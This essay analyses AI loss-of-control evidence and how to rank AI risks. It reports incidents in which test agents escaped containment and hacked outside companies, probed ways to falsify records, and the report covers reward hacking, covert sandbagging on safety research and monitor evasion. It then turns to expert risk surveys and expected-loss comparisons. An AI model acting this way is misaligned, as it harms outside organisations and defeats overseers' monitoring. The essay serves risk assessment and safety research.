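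Others put more blame on the test. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Booth that such environments are "notoriously insecure". OpenAI had let the agents connect to a service for downloading software, so the environment was never fully sealed. Khlaaf has also audited systems like those in nuclear plants, which operators often physically disconnect from the internet. Hamiel (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident*, accepted that AI was making advances in hacking but urged security specialists to keep the event in perspective. The blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* argues that 17,600 recorded actions "do not make a rogue AI", and distinguishes what the models did from what the surrounding system allowed.

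Weak containment explains how the agents got out, but not why so many of them went on to attack another company, sometimes after noting that this was probably unauthorised. In early July, after OpenAI had removed the old messages and closed one route, agents in the next round of tests found new ways to communicate and get online within about a day. This also suggests a stable tendency rather than a fluke, at least under those test conditions.

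The sceptics are right that the conditions were unusual. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, given many of them impossible tasks and removed safeguards that greatly reduce this behaviour. Everything the agents did was also in pursuit of a test score, however indirectly. The incident is therefore good evidence that a developer can temporarily lose control of a large group of agents, but poor evidence that a model would try to escape in ordinary use. It was not "contained", though, because the agents reached the systems of several outside organisations.

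### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search the records of hacking tests it had run on its own Claude models. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covers 141,006 test runs and describes three incidents in which the models broke into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in an offline simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet.

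The three models behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, assumed that the company was part of the exercise and continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site, and 15 real systems installed it. The model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- An unreleased research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

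In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude repeatedly described the internet as simulated in its written reasoning. *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticised this defence and called for better thinking about what a model "believes" when its reasoning is motivated.

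Anthropic withdrew its interpretation in September. Its researchers had restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and changed the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the setting was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the earlier conversation were much more likely to judge that it came from a real system. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

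Anthropic also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious. In all four cases one agent was working alone on its assigned task, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence. That makes these incidents less alarming than the one at OpenAI, where agents cooperated on a large scale and about 7% of the records outside investigators examined contained small tests of ways to falsify the records.

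Anyone compiling a risk list should check that incident records are up to date. The OECD monitor's entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), dates from 1 September. It mentions three organisations and attributes the malfunction to badly configured test environments, which was Anthropic's main explanation in July. Anyone relying on that entry alone would miss the fourth incident and the evidence of misalignment.

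### Capability

METR measures capability partly by a model's "time horizon". A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure in March 2025 was about one hour. On METR's mostly software-based tasks, the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold each year.

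A long time horizon doesn't show that a model could resist engineers who were trying to stop it. Nobody opposes the model in these tasks, and it still fails half of them. If an escape required success at five tasks of that difficulty in a row, one attempt would work about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). But a developer may run many copies of a model, and with 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 96%. The attempts would not be fully independent, but agents that shared their discoveries, as the ones at OpenAI did, might need fewer attempts.

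The July incident is more direct evidence, because the agents found previously unknown security flaws and got into systems that professionals were defending. But it does not show that they could have stayed there. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk of "rogue deployments", meaning agents running without their developer's permission, at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to a summary on a data website, URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), METR found that agents could plausibly start a minimal rogue deployment but could not make it highly robust.

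Capability could also rise faster if AI systems took over more of the research that improves them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Misaligned behaviour

Cheating on tasks is one of the easiest forms of misalignment to count, and OpenAI named it as a main cause of the July incident. In early December, the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for AI agents across 25 scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026).

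| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Advanced models cheat at very different rates. The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, and Google has models near both ends. Even a low rate can matter at scale, since an agent that cheated in 0.8% of a million tasks would produce 8,000 cases. Most would probably be trivial, and a rate from chosen test scenarios may not apply to everyday work.

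Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that rewarded cheating or left room for it. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not go as far. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can cause dangerous behaviour, though Anthropic doesn't claim it is the only cause.

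OpenAI reported a less visible problem in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks, presented either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version, and did not disclose that it was doing worse. GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap, so Astra's gap probably wasn't just due to the safety tasks being harder.

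The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. Some of the tasks involved teaching other models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI thought openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right. The concealment is relevant to loss of control because developers rely on AI for part of their safety research and could draw false conclusions from deliberately poor work. OpenAI did not find the exact cause, but the gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

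The same model did well on a different test, which OpenAI based on the Hugging Face incident. In that test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without the usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Developers can evidently reduce a behaviour once they know to look for it, but that gives little assurance about behaviours they haven't yet discovered.

Models continue to show other kinds of misconduct in staged scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes advanced models sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers. Like other contrived tests, these cases don't show how often such misconduct would happen outside the tests.

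### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would otherwise. Let a be the share of test runs that the model recognises, r₁ its rate of misbehaviour in those runs and r₂ its rate in the others:

observed rate = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₂

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model recognises 80% of its tests and always behaves well in them, but misbehaves in 5% of the rest. Testers would see misbehaviour in 1% of all tests, a fifth of the rate in situations that the model takes to be real. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this problem among its limitations and warns that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

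A simulation can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because the model may do things there that it would not do if it thought people could get hurt. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models caused harm only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so the 30% figure may overstate the danger. But Mythos 5 had made the same statement during the real incident, when it was false, so such a statement from a model isn't reassuring.

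Tests are most informative when a model does something surprising. A model that breaks into a system is able to do so, but one that fails may lack the ability or be holding back. Likewise, a clean record doesn't prove a harmful behaviour is absent. Even if the model never recognised that it was being tested, 300 runs without misbehaviour would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%.

Rare behaviour is easy to miss in testing. The incidents Anthropic disclosed in July involved six runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, a test with 1,000 runs would have about a 4% chance of catching at least one. The rate could be far higher among runs that reached real systems, because many of the others may never have had the opportunity. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal misalignment this severe. Its researchers had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted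 solution and mixed signs of simulation and reality.

Researchers can reduce the problem by replaying records of real events with small changes, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. They can also check whether a model's internal activity matches what it writes. In Mythos 5, this gave only weak evidence that the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state, so the method cannot yet reliably detect lies.

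### Access

The incidents leave little doubt that agents can get access their developers did not intend them to have. OpenAI's agents had to break through barriers, while Anthropic's used a connection left open by mistake. In a separate case that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after testers had deliberately given it access. Booth adds an earlier example, in which Anthropic learned that a version of Mythos had gained unauthorised access when the model emailed a researcher.

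Overcoming a barrier takes more ability and persistence from a model than using an open connection. But cases where people left a connection open by mistake matter just as much for estimating the probability of access, because an agent needs no special skill if people regularly make that mistake.

In all these incidents the agents reached ordinary company systems, and none is known to have gained control of a power grid, a hospital or a weapon. Booth reasonably notes that similar behaviour inside a critical system could have been much worse, but that case is hypothetical.

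### Detection

Detection failed, at least temporarily, several times in 2026. OpenAI had signs of the behaviour almost eight weeks before it understood what was happening. Anthropic's first disclosure involved three organisations, and the two it could reach had noticed nothing. The fourth incident took place in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. However, Hugging Face's staff and AI tools detected and stopped the activity on its systems.

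Both companies say better monitoring would have helped. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning but had not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its own incidents. These results are encouraging, but both companies ran the checks after the incidents, when they knew what to look for.

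Monitors can also fail while they are running. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reviews records after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to classify the setting as simulated. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research. OpenAI had written when it released the model that if Astra covertly held back, "we would likely be unable to catch it", as quoted by Transformer. In OpenAI's tests, Astra-class models could evade monitors when researchers instructed them to, although Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions overall.

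### Recovery and harm

People recovered control in every known case. When Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents, some of them noted that their access was gone and waited. OpenAI later stopped the tests and locked away the research model. Neither company described a model resisting a shutdown, and Anthropic stated that none of its models had tried to copy itself elsewhere.

However, OpenAI did not recover quickly. The repairs in early July failed to keep the agents offline, and after Hugging Face locked them out, agents spent almost another week breaking further into OpenAI's network. The company also had a large advantage because the agents were running on computers it could switch off. There is no comparable real case of engineers trying to remove a capable model that had copied itself onto other people's machines.

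The victims lost private data and had to repair their systems, which is far below any catalogue's threshold for catastrophe. Explaining how a break-in like this could lead to thousands of deaths still requires an argument for each step, and the outcome depends heavily on what the agents could reach and how long they could keep their access.

### The overall judgement

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities for a severe loss of control, and the July incident was not severe enough to prove them wrong. But their judgement depended on capability, which has changed quickly. Bengio and colleagues stopped taking evidence in December 2025. If METR's doubling time held from then on, time horizons had grown about eightfold by November 2026. In August, OpenAI said its models were approaching a level of capability "that could allow for real loss of control".

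METR's October review supports a similar conclusion for more recent models. Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment from very low in its previous report to low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was relatively light and relied solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

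The table shows how far real events now support each link in the chain, and what still depends on experiments or argument.

| Link | What real events have established | What they have not |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Agents can find new flaws and break into defended systems | That they could hold out against people trying to stop them |
| Misaligned behaviour | Models take harmful actions that nobody asked for, in pursuit of a task | That a model has a lasting aim of escaping human control |
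| Access | Agents reach outside systems through both break-ins and human mistakes | That they could control critical infrastructure or weapons |
| Detection fails | Developers have missed incidents for weeks or months | That a model could stay hidden from good monitoring for long |
| Recovery fails | One attempted repair failed, but people later regained control | That an AI system could make recovery impossible |
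| Harm at scale | Limited theft of data and damage to systems | Any catastrophe |

Evidence from real events is strongest for the early links, while the case for lasting loss of control still depends mostly on argument. METR's reassurance covers Anthropic's models only as of 15 July 2026. If limited capability was the main thing keeping the risk low, each more capable model needs a new assessment.

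## Scoring unlike risks on one scale

To rank fraud, terrorist recruitment, election deepfakes and loss of control, a compiler has to express them all in the same units, for example by asking experts for numbers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about the 24 categories in the MIT database. Their survey was a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and may revise them after seeing the others' anonymous answers and reasons.

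### How the panel gave its scores

The team invited 826 people from its own database and on other participants' recommendations, and 163 completed the survey. Other respondents came through a public sign-up form and professional networks. All respondents needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. More than two-thirds of those who named an employer worked at universities or other research organisations, and only nine people worked for companies that build the most advanced AI.

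In September 2025 the experts gave their first ratings and could explain them. In October they saw how everyone had answered, read the anonymous comments and could change their ratings. They did the same in November with the October results. In total, 214 people finished all three rounds. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people scored each one.

For each risk, an expert spread 100 points over five levels of harm to show how likely each level was by 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The team deliberately kept the second description short, so one expert may have imagined a few safety audits and another a strict licensing system.

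The points also give an average severity from 1 to 5. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* has an example in which an expert gives 20 points to negligible harm, 30 to minor, 30 to substantial, 15 to severe and 5 to catastrophic:

severity = (0.20 × 1) + (0.30 × 2) + (0.30 × 3) + (0.15 × 4) + (0.05 × 5) = 2.55

### The scores

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With mitigations, five stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

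The table shows the categories closest to fraud, election deepfakes and loss of control. Terrorist recruitment has no category of its own, so it has no score. Saeri and colleagues give exact figures for some risks and plot the others on a chart, so several entries are limits inferred from their text.

| Category | Experts in the field | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With mitigations |
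|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| AI pursuing its own goals (misalignment) | 125 | At most 3.44 | About 17% | 9% |
| False or misleading information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 96 | At most 3.44 | Above 5% | 5–10% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 93 | At most 3.44 | Above 5% | 5–10% |
| Loss of human agency | 127 | At most 3.44 | Above 5% | 5–10% |

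None of these is a score for loss of control as a whole, which the MIT scheme splits between dangerous capabilities, misalignment and loss of human agency. The false information category covers AI systems that mislead people inadvertently, such as a chatbot that gets a fact wrong, while election deepfakes belong under disinformation.

Misalignment's score fell by eight points with mitigations, one of the largest drops. But as Saeri and colleagues point out, risks with high scores had further to fall. Misalignment lost a little under half of its score, a similar proportion to dangerous capabilities and weapons, so the drop doesn't show that experts consider it unusually easy to fix.

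Combining the 18 scores would also be a mistake. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. But the risks are not independent, and some overlap, so one event could count under several. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If the catastrophes overlapped as much as possible, the chance of at least one would be 21.5%, the highest single score. The panel did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe.

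According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, most risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". MIT Sloan, the university's business school, used the heading "Catastrophic risks from AI are far above standard tolerability thresholds". Saeri and colleagues are more careful in a footnote to the paper, calling 10% a reference level for comparing the risks and describing the scores as summaries of belief, not real-world frequencies. The frameworks they cite include guidelines for dams, where engineers can check their estimates against past failures, but the panel had no such record for AI catastrophes. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, told Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that the team was "not saying these things are definitely going to happen".

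### What an average can hide

Saeri and colleagues chose five risks by average severity, but Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that the five stood out with higher probabilities. The five include false information, with a 12.8% chance of catastrophe, but not misalignment, with about 17%. Their average severity scores range only from 3.44 to 3.49, so their order means very little.

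Readers can easily come across both rankings. The paper's main table uses average severity, while MIT's interactive chart, *AI Priority Risk View*, sorts the risks by catastrophe score unless the user changes the setting. The chart's description misleadingly calls that score the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic", when experts actually spread points across all five levels. A score of 21.5% means that experts put an average of 21.5 points on catastrophe, not that 21.5% of them expected one.

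Average severity also understates rare disasters. Each level stands for losses at least a hundred times as large as the level below but scores only one point higher. Suppose one risk is certain to cause a severe loss of $1 billion, while another has a 50% chance of causing a minor loss of $100,000 and a 50% chance of causing a catastrophic loss of $1 trillion. The first scores 4 and the second 3.5, yet the second has an expected loss of about $500 billion, 500 times as much. A compiler worried about loss of control should therefore look at the catastrophe score, and one who ranks by average severity should explain why.

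An average across experts can hide a split. If 80 of 100 experts gave a catastrophe a 2% chance and the other 20 gave it 60%, the average would be 13.6%, a figure none of them gave. Saeri and colleagues found that the experts disagreed most about catastrophic outcomes, so the averages for those outcomes may hide such splits. In one summary of comments on misalignment, some panellists thought it could be "rapidly catastrophic", while others thought it implausible with current types of AI.

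### How the severity scale treats each risk

The scale defines each level for ten kinds of harm. The table gives four of them, shortened from the version that MIT FutureTech published.

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Toxic or malicious content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most | Moderately offensive content at most |
| 2. Minor | None, but some severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns | Harmful misinformation affecting thousands |
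| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Incitement to violence affecting thousands |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | Mass radicalisation |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse | Global breakdown of truth and trust |

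**Election deepfakes** start near the bottom of the scale, which rates election interference as "minor", the same level as a loss of $10,000 to $1 million. A deepfake that changed the winner of a national election could still be minor by this definition, unless an expert decided that it had undermined democratic institutions. But the full scale also lists "nationwide disinformation", under malicious content, as an example of level 4, "severe". Experts were supposed to use the highest level that applied, so a nationwide deepfake campaign should probably count as severe. An expert who looked only at the column on democracy could easily have rated it two levels lower.

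When all the experts could choose from the full list, 22.1% named disinformation among the three risks that worried them most. It ranked third out of 24, although it was not among the top five for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may give weight to harms the scale doesn't capture, or that some risks come to mind more easily when people judge outside their own fields. The low starting point for election interference may also have contributed to the gap.

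**Terrorist recruitment** reaches level 4 if it amounts to mass radicalisation, but recruiting one attacker who kills five people is level 3. Recruitment could hardly reach level 5 through deaths alone. Even if AI had recruited every terrorist and worldwide terrorism deaths stayed at their 2024 level for five years, the total would be about 37,500, far below a million. To call recruitment catastrophic, an expert would have to imagine something like a civil war or an attack with a weapon of mass destruction, and such an attack might well belong in the weapons category instead.

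Fraud's score depends almost entirely on the financial column. The team first set the threshold for catastrophe at $10 billion. When it tried out the survey on six experts, it learned that this was too low, because estimates of the annual damage from some risks were already higher. It raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the top of level 4 at $10 billion, so losses between those two amounts have no level.

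Fraud could fall into that gap. The FBI's $893 million in AI-related losses for 2025 would come to about $4.5 billion over five years, which counts as severe. The Consumer Federation of America's estimate for the same year, $6.3 billion, would come to $31.5 billion, which is between levels. Under the original threshold, $31.5 billion would have counted as a catastrophe, and fraud might have had the highest score of all. One panellist wrote that AI scams already cost more than $20 billion a year, which adds up to a catastrophe in five years. That could be true worldwide, but both American estimates are far lower.

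The panellist had divided $100 billion by five, treating the threshold as a total for all harm over the five years. The survey question was how likely each level of harm was "to occur" over five years, and an expert could also take that to mean harm from a single event. Fraud would then score much lower, as it does under California's law.

The survey also didn't ask specifically for AI's marginal effect. A panellist rating unequal performance across groups asked whether to count the absolute harm or only the difference from a world without AI. The choice matters much more for fraud than for misalignment.

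Loss of control has the opposite problem, because the top level has no upper limit. An accident that killed just over a million people and the extinction of all eight billion would both score 5, although the second is about 8,000 times as deadly. None of the ten columns measures whether people could regain control. An expert who expected people to peacefully and permanently hand over important decisions would have to score that as damage to rights or democracy.

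On this scale, a risk that mainly costs money can qualify as catastrophic much more easily than one that mainly kills people. American regulators typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so by their standards a million deaths would be worth over $10 trillion. The scale reaches catastrophe at $100 billion, less than a hundredth of that. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge a similar mismatch, suggesting that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

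### How far to trust the panel

Saeri and colleagues list several reasons why the scores may be too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and they rated the fields they work in, which may worry them even more. The team chose specialists because telling 24 technical risks apart takes detailed knowledge. But specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do.

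If everyone exaggerated to the same degree, the ranking would still be right. But different groups of people scored different risks, so a gap between the scores for fraud and misalignment could partly reflect differences between the 93 people who rated one and the 125 who rated the other. The whole panel considered every risk only in the question about top concerns.

For misalignment, the experts also had no base rate to start from. The Delphi method can correct a misunderstanding or bring a good argument to everyone's attention, but a third round of discussion can't supply the missing base rate.

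The scores are also more than a year old. The panel finished eight months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Panellists saw a comment suggesting that advanced models could complete engineering tasks of 40 to 80 hours on their own by 2030. At the rate of growth METR reported in November 2026, time horizons would pass 80 hours in about six months. Panellists who relied on the slower forecast might give higher scores now, though they have also seen people regain control after every known incident.

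### What forecasting tournaments add

In a forecasting tournament, participants estimate the probability of defined events and often try to persuade one another. The best known on this subject is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which included specialists and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The typical specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, compared with about 0.4% for the typical superforecaster.

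Saeri and colleagues quote estimates from a forecasting tournament of between 0.01% and 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030, far below those of their own Delphi panel. Much of the difference comes from the definition of catastrophe. The tournament required about 800 million deaths, while the panel required one million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to institutions.

We can roughly estimate how much the definition matters by supposing that an event that kills 100 times as many people is 10 times less likely. Raising the threshold from 1 million deaths to 800 million would then divide the probability by √800, or about 28, reducing the panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities to about 0.8%. That is roughly twice the top of the tournament range but more than 70 times the bottom. The definition could therefore explain most of the gap between the panel and the tournament's specialists,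 but not the gap between the panel and the superforecasters.

The age of the forecasts may explain some of the rest, because the tournament ended before ChatGPT came out. Superforecasters also earned their reputation mostly on questions whose answers were known within a year or two, so their record doesn't show that they can judge something unprecedented. Neither group has a track record on AI catastrophes, so a careful compiler would quote both groups' estimates.

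Saeri and colleagues also describe their results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". This is weak support because 20% and 2% are an order of magnitude apart and could justify very different policies. The Metaculus question they cite uses another threshold, 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss.

### A steady loss against a possible disaster

The international standard for risk management, ISO 31000, advises ranking risks by their impact weighted by likelihood, according to Saeri and colleagues. A simple example shows what happens when a compiler does this with fraud and loss of control. Suppose that AI-assisted fraud is certain to cost $20 billion a year for five years, and that a loss of control would cost $10 trillion if it happened in that time:

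fraud: 100% × $20 billion × 5 = $100 billion

loss of control: 1% × $10 trillion = $100 billion

At a probability of 1%, the two risks are equal. The table shows how the ranking changes at other probabilities. Those probabilities come from people using different definitions of catastrophe, so the table illustrates how far a ranking can move and does not estimate either risk.

| Chance of the $10 trillion loss | Where the figure comes from | Expected loss | Compared with fraud |
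|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Lowest tournament estimate | $1 billion | One hundredth |
| 0.35% | Highest tournament estimate | $35 billion | About a third |
| 1% | Break-even point | $100 billion | Equal |
| 9% | Delphi panel on misalignment, with mitigations | $900 billion | 9 times |
| 17% | Delphi panel on misalignment, business as usual | $1.7 trillion | 17 times |

The tournament estimates alone differ by a factor of 35. Someone who trusts the superforecasters would rank fraud far above loss of control, and someone who trusts the panel would do the reverse, even if they agreed on all the facts about fraud. A better estimate of the disputed probability would help much more than better crime statistics.

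The comparison also depends on the size of the catastrophe. The panel's 17% was the probability of any catastrophe, which in financial terms starts at $100 billion. If every misalignment catastrophe cost exactly that, the expected loss would be $17 billion, and losses from fraud would be about six times as large. The scale's top level runs from $100 billion to more than $10 trillion, and its scores don't show where in that range the experts thought a catastrophe would fall.

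The break-even point also moves if a compiler counts only the harm that AI adds. If 90% of the fraud would have happened anyway, AI's contribution is $10 billion, and loss of control matches it at a probability of 0.1%. That is still above the superforecasters' 0.01% and below the panel's figures.

### What expected loss leaves out

An expected loss doesn't show whether people could recover. Banks can refund victims and learn from each fraud, and a country can rerun an annulled election. One panellist compared AI-enabled cyberattacks to earthquakes, which people can't prevent but can prepare for and rebuild after. Another expected society to depend so heavily on millions of AI agents that people couldn't "just turn it off". They thought this would be almost impossible to reverse, and that the best chance of avoiding it might come before 2030. Scoring only the harm done by 2030 would leave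 out most of the damage from this dependence.

A compiler can include some of this by counting the harm over more years. A loss of control that cost $1 trillion a year would total $2 trillion if people ended it after two years and $50 trillion if it lasted 50. But the larger total still doesn't include everything that people lose when they can no longer change course.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a decision can't be undone, it can be worth waiting to learn more. Suppose a government could save $10 billion by handing a public service to an AI system, with a 5% chance that the system fails and saves nothing. Waiting a year would cost $2 billion and would reveal whether the system was safe.

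| Choice | If a failure costs $20 billion to undo | If a failure is permanent and costs $300 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | Expected gain of $8.5 billion | Expected loss of $5.5 billion |
| Wait a year | Expected gain of $7.5 billion | Expected gain of $7.5 billion |

Officials should go ahead with the handover if they can undo it and correct any mistake later, but they should wait if they can't, even though the chance of failure is the same. A risk list that gives only the expected loss from acting now would leave out the value of waiting.

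Irreversibility shouldn't settle every comparison, though. If a compiler treated human extinction as an infinite loss, any probability above zero, however poorly supported, would outweigh all the fraud in the world. Misuse can also do permanent harm, since terrorist attacks kill people and a retired person who loses their savings to fraud may never replace them. A separate column for how hard each harm is to reverse would inform readers without deciding the ranking.

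Expected loss also treats a $40,000 loss the same whether it falls on a pensioner or a bank, and it doesn't show how much a particular measure would reduce a risk. Saeri and colleagues asked experts how dangerous each risk was, but not which measures would work or what they would cost. In the break-even example, $1 billion spent on bank security might cut fraud by a fifth and prevent $20 billion in losses. The same sum spent on AI safety might lower the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.9%, which is worth $10 billion. Fraud would then deserve the money first, even though the two risks have the same expected loss. If the AI safety spending lowered the chance to 0.5% instead, it would be worth $50 billion, and AI safety would come first.

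## Deciding whether the four belong on one list

After scoring the four risks, whoever compiles the list still has to decide whether to publish them together. A finance ministry that funds both the police and AI research would want fraud and loss of control in one document, but a bank's fraud team would have little use for the pages on loss of control.

### The case for one list

The same general-purpose models can contribute to several of the risks. A chatbot that writes a convincing fake message from a bank can also write to a terrorist group's sympathisers. GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, ran some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The overlap is partial because simple voice-cloning and image tools are enough for many scams and deepfakes.

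Some safeguards also work against more than one risk. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defences against misuse, such as better cybersecurity and sturdier infrastructure, would also protect people from a misaligned system.

Separate lists can make a safeguard that reduces more than one risk look like poor value. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a $10 million system for spotting stolen passwords would prevent $8 million in fraud and $7 million in expected damage from runaway agents. The system costs more than it saves on either risk alone, but it saves $15 million in total.

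The risks could also worsen one another. An AI agent that needed money or passwords might get them by deceiving people, as a human fraudster does. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argues for managing short-term and long-term risks together because early decisions can limit later ones.

Governments also have to pay for everything from one budget. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) compares setting priorities among AI risks to hospital triage. Officials with four separate lists would still have to decide how much money each risk gets, but they would have no single place to compare the risks.

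### The case for separate lists

The people who respond to the four risks mostly work in different organisations and to different timetables.

| Risk | Main responders | When they have to act |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted fraud | Police and banks | Every day, ideally before a payment goes through |
| Terrorist recruitment | Counter-terrorism units and online platforms | Over months or years, before a recruit turns to violence |
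| Election deepfakes | Election authorities, platforms and campaigns | Before people vote, sometimes within hours |
| Loss of control | AI developers and their regulators | Mostly in advance, because recovery might fail |

The strength of the evidence differs too, so a shared list can make human extinction look as well established as fraud. It can also lead a reader who considers rogue AI science fiction to dismiss the whole list, including fraud.

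Narayanan and Kapoor also object to relabelling existing dangers as AI risks. They argue that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, since the same controls on dangerous materials work whether or not a terrorist used a chatbot. Their argument fits fraud even better. A bank that checks whether the name on an account matches can stop a scam without knowing who or what wrote the message, so most fraud probably belongs on a general list of fraud risks, while loss of control has no older list to which it could return.

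### Does talk of extreme risk distract from present harm?

Some critics think extreme risks take attention away from everything else. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, writes that safety concerns "completely hijacked" public and policy discussion of AI in September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident and an Anthropic researcher's public resignation. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) argues more mildly that extreme risks are possible, but that more urgent harms should come first because researchers have limited resources.

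Britain's House of Lords took a similar view, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from nearer risks, such as terrorist content and disinformation. But they also said catastrophe could not be ruled out.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates the causal steps that the distraction claim depends on. In one version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, makes technology executives more prominent, and leads companies to steer public debate towards the future. For each effect, anyone making the claim has to show that the talk caused it and that it then drew attention away from present harms. Executives, for example, might be prominent simply because they run large companies.

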